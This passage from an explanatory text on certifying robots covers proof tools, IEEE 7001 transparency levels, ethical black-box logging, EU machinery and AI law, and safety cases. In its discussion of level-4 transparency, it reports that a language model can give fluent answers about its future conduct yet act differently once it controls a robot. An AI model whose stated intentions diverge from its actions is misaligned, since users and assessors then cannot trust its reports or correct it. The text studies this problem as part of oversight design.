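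A proof that is easy to produce also does not guarantee that the model matches the robot. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model generated a given reply, consists of a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and the running code. Its developers do not promise that the three agree, and someone has to compare them by hand, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve could eventually help with a different problem, detecting when a manufacturer submits one model for inspection and installs another. Generating the proofs currently makes the language model about 72 times more expensive to run per processor, so FlashProve would suit occasional audits better than use on a moving robot.

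Finally, no prover can prove a false claim. A vision-language-action model would probably drive the robot into the bedroom at the wrong moment under some combination of light, clothing and camera angle. A more efficient search might find that combination sooner, but the engineers would still have to fit the lock.

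## What do users, standards and laws require before deployment?

A proof about the lock on a bedroom door may satisfy the engineer who fitted it, but other people have questions of their own before a robot moves in. Charisi and colleagues point out that designers, users and regulators each need to see as much of its ethical workings as their own purpose requires. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard on transparency from the IEEE, an engineering association, that distinguishes five groups:

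- **Users** need to know what the robot does and why, so that they neither fear it nor trust it too much.
- **Bystanders** need to recognise it as a machine and know what data it collects about them.
- **Safety certifiers** need to see how the manufacturer verified and validated it.
- **Accident investigators** need to find out what happened and how the robot came to act as it did.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need to interpret the investigators' findings for a court or an insurer. They may also ask whether the company assessed the ethical risks.

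Transparency here covers any honest information about the causes of a robot's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. Even a printed manual counts, so a robot with an opaque design can score above zero for transparency.

### Four levels for users

Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, and IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* confirms that it has five levels for each group. The definitions below come from a version of the 2021 draft shortened for robots. The examples apply them to the household robot.

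| Level | What users get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | "The robot knocks and waits for an answer before it enters a bedroom." |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | An app where the user moves a figure around a floor plan and watches the robot respond |
| 3 | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" | "I came in because I heard you say 'come in'." |
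| 4 | An answer to "What would you do if ...?" | "If you fell while dressing, I would come in without waiting." |

The draft leaves level 5 undefined for users. The levels are not cumulative, so a manufacturer can provide the simulation instead of the manual.

Level 4 is the most useful before deployment. If a resident had asked the smart home that would not evacuate what it would do in a fire at night, the answer would have exposed the fault. But this works only if the answer comes from running the real decision program on that case. A language model can answer such questions fluently and still act differently once it controls a robot, as in the trials by Sun and colleagues. An assessor who only checks that the robot has a "what would you do if" function would miss such a mismatch, although the standard's definition requires honesty.

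### Does seeing the plan help?

In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson tested whether a live diagram of a robot's plan helps untrained people understand it. They ran one experiment online with a video of the robot and another in person. In both, people who saw the diagram understood the robot's behaviour substantially better than people who saw only the robot. In one condition, better understanding was associated with a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking", which the researchers had not expected, though ratings of its intelligence did not change.

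People who understand a robot better may still misjudge how far to trust it. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made people over-confident in a model, and they warn of automation bias, the tendency to assume that an automated system is right. A robot's explanations could easily have this effect because they usually concern its decisions, not its sensors. A resident who has heard many sensible reasons for the robot's movements may stop checking whether it has noticed a person behind the sofa. A good user study would therefore also ask people to predict when the robot will fail.

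### The ethical black box

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can work out why a crash happened. Bremner and colleagues describe Winfield and Jirotka's proposal for a robot equivalent, the "ethical black box", which would record sensor data and the control processes that acted on it. Manufacturers of partly autonomous vehicles have tended to let only their own experts see such data. Bremner and colleagues want outsiders to be able to examine it, even if companies fear being held liable.

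IEEE 7001's levels for accident investigators show what such a recorder might hold. Suppose the household robot enters the bedroom at 8:14 while the resident is dressing:

| Level | What the draft requires | What the investigator finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings | The robot comes in while the radio is playing |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | The microphone picked up speech at 8:13:58, and the wheels started at 8:14:01 |
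| 3 | The same log in a standard format, with high-level decisions | At 8:14:00 the robot decided to enter |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | It believed that the resident had said "come in" |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | A timeline shows the sound, the belief and the movement side by side |

These levels are cumulative. With levels 1 to 4, the investigator can work out that the robot mistook a voice on the radio for the resident's. With only the first two, the investigator could not rule out a faulty microphone, a bad rule or a planning error.

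Bremner and colleagues make the same point about records of sensor data and control processes: they are not enough unless a person can also follow how the robot got from the data to its conclusion. The NAO's logging module, for instance, stored measurements, beliefs and the rule applied. To reconstruct a decision fully, an investigator would want each entry to contain:

- the time and the software version
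- the robot's beliefs, and the sensor reading behind each one
- every option it considered, including those it rejected
- the predicted result of each option
- the rule that settled the choice.

It is easy to forget to record the options a robot rejected. An explanation such as "I entered because I heard an answer" leaves out whether the robot also considered knocking again. With the complete log entry, an investigator could feed the same beliefs and options back into the decision module and check that it makes the same choice.

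A BDI agent produces most of this information as it runs. A vision-language-action model can log its camera images and motor commands, but it has no explicit belief or rule to record, so level 4 is largely unattainable. If asked afterwards for a reason, the model may give one that is unrelated to the actual cause. If a shield guards the model, the system can still log the shield's interventions with reasons, such as "blocked: person within one metre".

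The recorder also creates a privacy problem, because in this example it has filmed someone getting dressed to help investigate an intrusion on their privacy. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge the tension between transparency and privacy. One of their examples is a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner that reaches level 3 for investigators without recording any personal data. Level 3 includes the recording required by level 1, so this would be hard to achieve on a ward full of patients unless the recorder used a sensor that cannot identify them, such as a laser scanner.

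### Compliant at level 1

A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so "complies with IEEE 7001" reveals very little. Winfield and colleagues call such a bare statement misleading and ask for the level in each group. They give these profiles for two fictional products, the vacuum cleaner and a talking teddy bear with cameras for eyes:

| Group | Teddy bear | Hospital vacuum cleaner |
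|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers | 2 | 4 |

The vacuum cleaner's designers chose not to log reasons because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The bear converses through an online chatbot, which makes its behaviour much harder to explain, yet its log is less detailed than the vacuum cleaner's. The bear's scores describe the product as designed, while the vacuum cleaner's are targets. The draft sets no minimum score for either and leaves that choice to an ethical risk assessment.

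For certifiers, the lowest level requires documents that show how the manufacturer verified and validated the robot. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the checks. A manufacturer with a formal proof could hand over the model, the property and the checker, which would make the result unusually easy to reproduce. But a manufacturer can also comply with test results alone.

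### The Machinery Regulation

Machinery law is mandatory, unlike standards such as this one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most robots sold for work, but it excludes household appliances for domestic use that already come under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment, so it might not cover the household robot in a private home. It would be more likely to cover a similar robot built for care homes.

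Before selling such a robot, the manufacturer has to do roughly the following:

1. **Assess the risks.** This includes foreseeable misuse, and hazards that may arise as the robot's behaviour evolves in the intended way.
2. **Reduce them in a fixed order.** Safe design comes first, then protective measures such as guards, and finally warnings about whatever risk remains.
3. **Compile technical documentation.** It contains the risk assessment, the protective measures and the results of "design calculations, tests, inspections and examinations". If sensor data controls safety-related operations, it also describes, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how the manufacturer developed and tested it.
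4. **Complete a conformity assessment**, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark.

Some requirements apply specifically to autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". They must stay within their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at all times. Where relevant, they must tell operators what they are going to do and why. They must also record data about their software's safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. A separate log of safety software versions must cover five years.

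For many machines, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself, but a notified body, an outside organisation, must take part if a self-evolving system based on machine learning ensures a safety function. This gives manufacturers a reason to put a small conventional guard around a learned controller, as advocates of analysable architectures recommend. If the guard depends on a neural network to detect people, however, a notified body may still have to take part. It is also debatable whether a network that stops learning before sale is "self-evolving", because the regulation's list of definitions does not include the term.

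Some requirements read almost like temporal logic. "Errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations" could be written as □¬hazard (a hazard never occurs) for every possible logic error, which no finite number of tests can establish. Staying within a movement space is also a property that must always hold. The regulation does not require a proof of either property. If the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

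National authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as "unambiguous and understandable to humans", which fits a BDI agent well. For a neural network, an inspector could receive readable code but be unable to interpret the billions of numbers it multiplies.

The larger gap for ethical constraints is that these requirements cover only health and safety. A care robot that enters gently and touches nobody could satisfy all of them, even if it invades a resident's privacy by watching them dress.

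### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act has a wider aim, which includes protecting fundamental rights. It classifies some AI systems as high-risk and requires their providers to manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation and enable automatic logging. According to the text reproduced by Better Regulation, the logs must record events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use.

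These duties would originally have applied directly to high-risk AI in machinery, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed that. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is meanwhile the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Because the Commission is to add "health and safety requirements", it is unclear how much privacy protection will remain.

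The AI Act may still apply directly to some robots because of what they do. Its own list of high-risk uses includes emotion recognition, and the rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027. These rules could cover a care robot that reads distress from a resident's face, perhaps to follow the curtain rule.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the change. It describes a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague, leaving no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find the cause. If the brake counts as self-evolving, the Machinery Regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring the manufacturer to enable a one-year record of safety decisions. But the record is only for demonstrating conformity when a national authority asks, so the rule gives the driver no right to see it.

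None of these rules makes formal proof or an analysable architecture a condition of sale:

| | Formal proof? | Inspectable architecture? | What it does require |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | No | Only in part, at higher levels | Honest information suited to each group |
| Machinery Regulation | No | No, but some safety records and code on request | Documented risk assessment, safe design and test results |
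| AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No, but automatic logs | Risk management, data controls and documentation |

### A proof inside a safety case

A manufacturer can still use a proof as evidence, usually in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument divides one broad claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose engineers used Goal Structuring Notation, a way of drawing such arguments as diagrams.

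Nuclear inspection robots are a good example because a collision could damage a container of radioactive waste. (The Machinery Regulation excludes some of them, namely those whose compliance might undermine the safety of a nuclear installation.) Take the wheeled robot to which Benjumea and colleagues gave a safety agent. An illustrative safety case for it could begin with the claim that the robot never hits a storage drum, supported by four smaller claims:

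| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The laser scanner detects every drum in the robot's path in time | Tests in the store, including dust and awkward angles |
| The agent orders a stop in time whenever it believes an obstacle is too close | Model checking |
| No other component can override that order | Inspection of the code and message channels |
| The wheels stop the robot before it reaches the drum | Braking tests on the store's floor |

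The proof supports only the second claim, and only partly, because its formula has no deadline to match "in time". The team would also have to measure how quickly the agent responds.

Anyone who relies on a proof also has to show that the formula expresses the requirement, that the model matches the installed code and that the verification environment includes obstacles. Each of these claims needs separate evidence, such as a review by a second engineer or a test that deliberately triggers the stop.

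Farrell and colleagues also describe a safety project for a drone that inspects underground mines. If the drone loses its signal, it must retrace its path and land without hitting anything or causing a fire or explosion. The team derived safety requirements from a hazard analysis and tested the drone in a laboratory and a simulator. They also did a dependent failure analysis to find any single fault that could defeat several safeguards at once. For the nuclear robot, such an analysis should check whether the navigation software and the safety agent rely on the same laser scanner, because a dirty lens could then leave both without usable sensor data.

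A safety case also helps after deployment, because it shows which evidence a change affects. If the store gets a smoother floor, the team has to repeat the braking tests but not the model checking. If someone updates the agent, the team has to repeat the model checking too.
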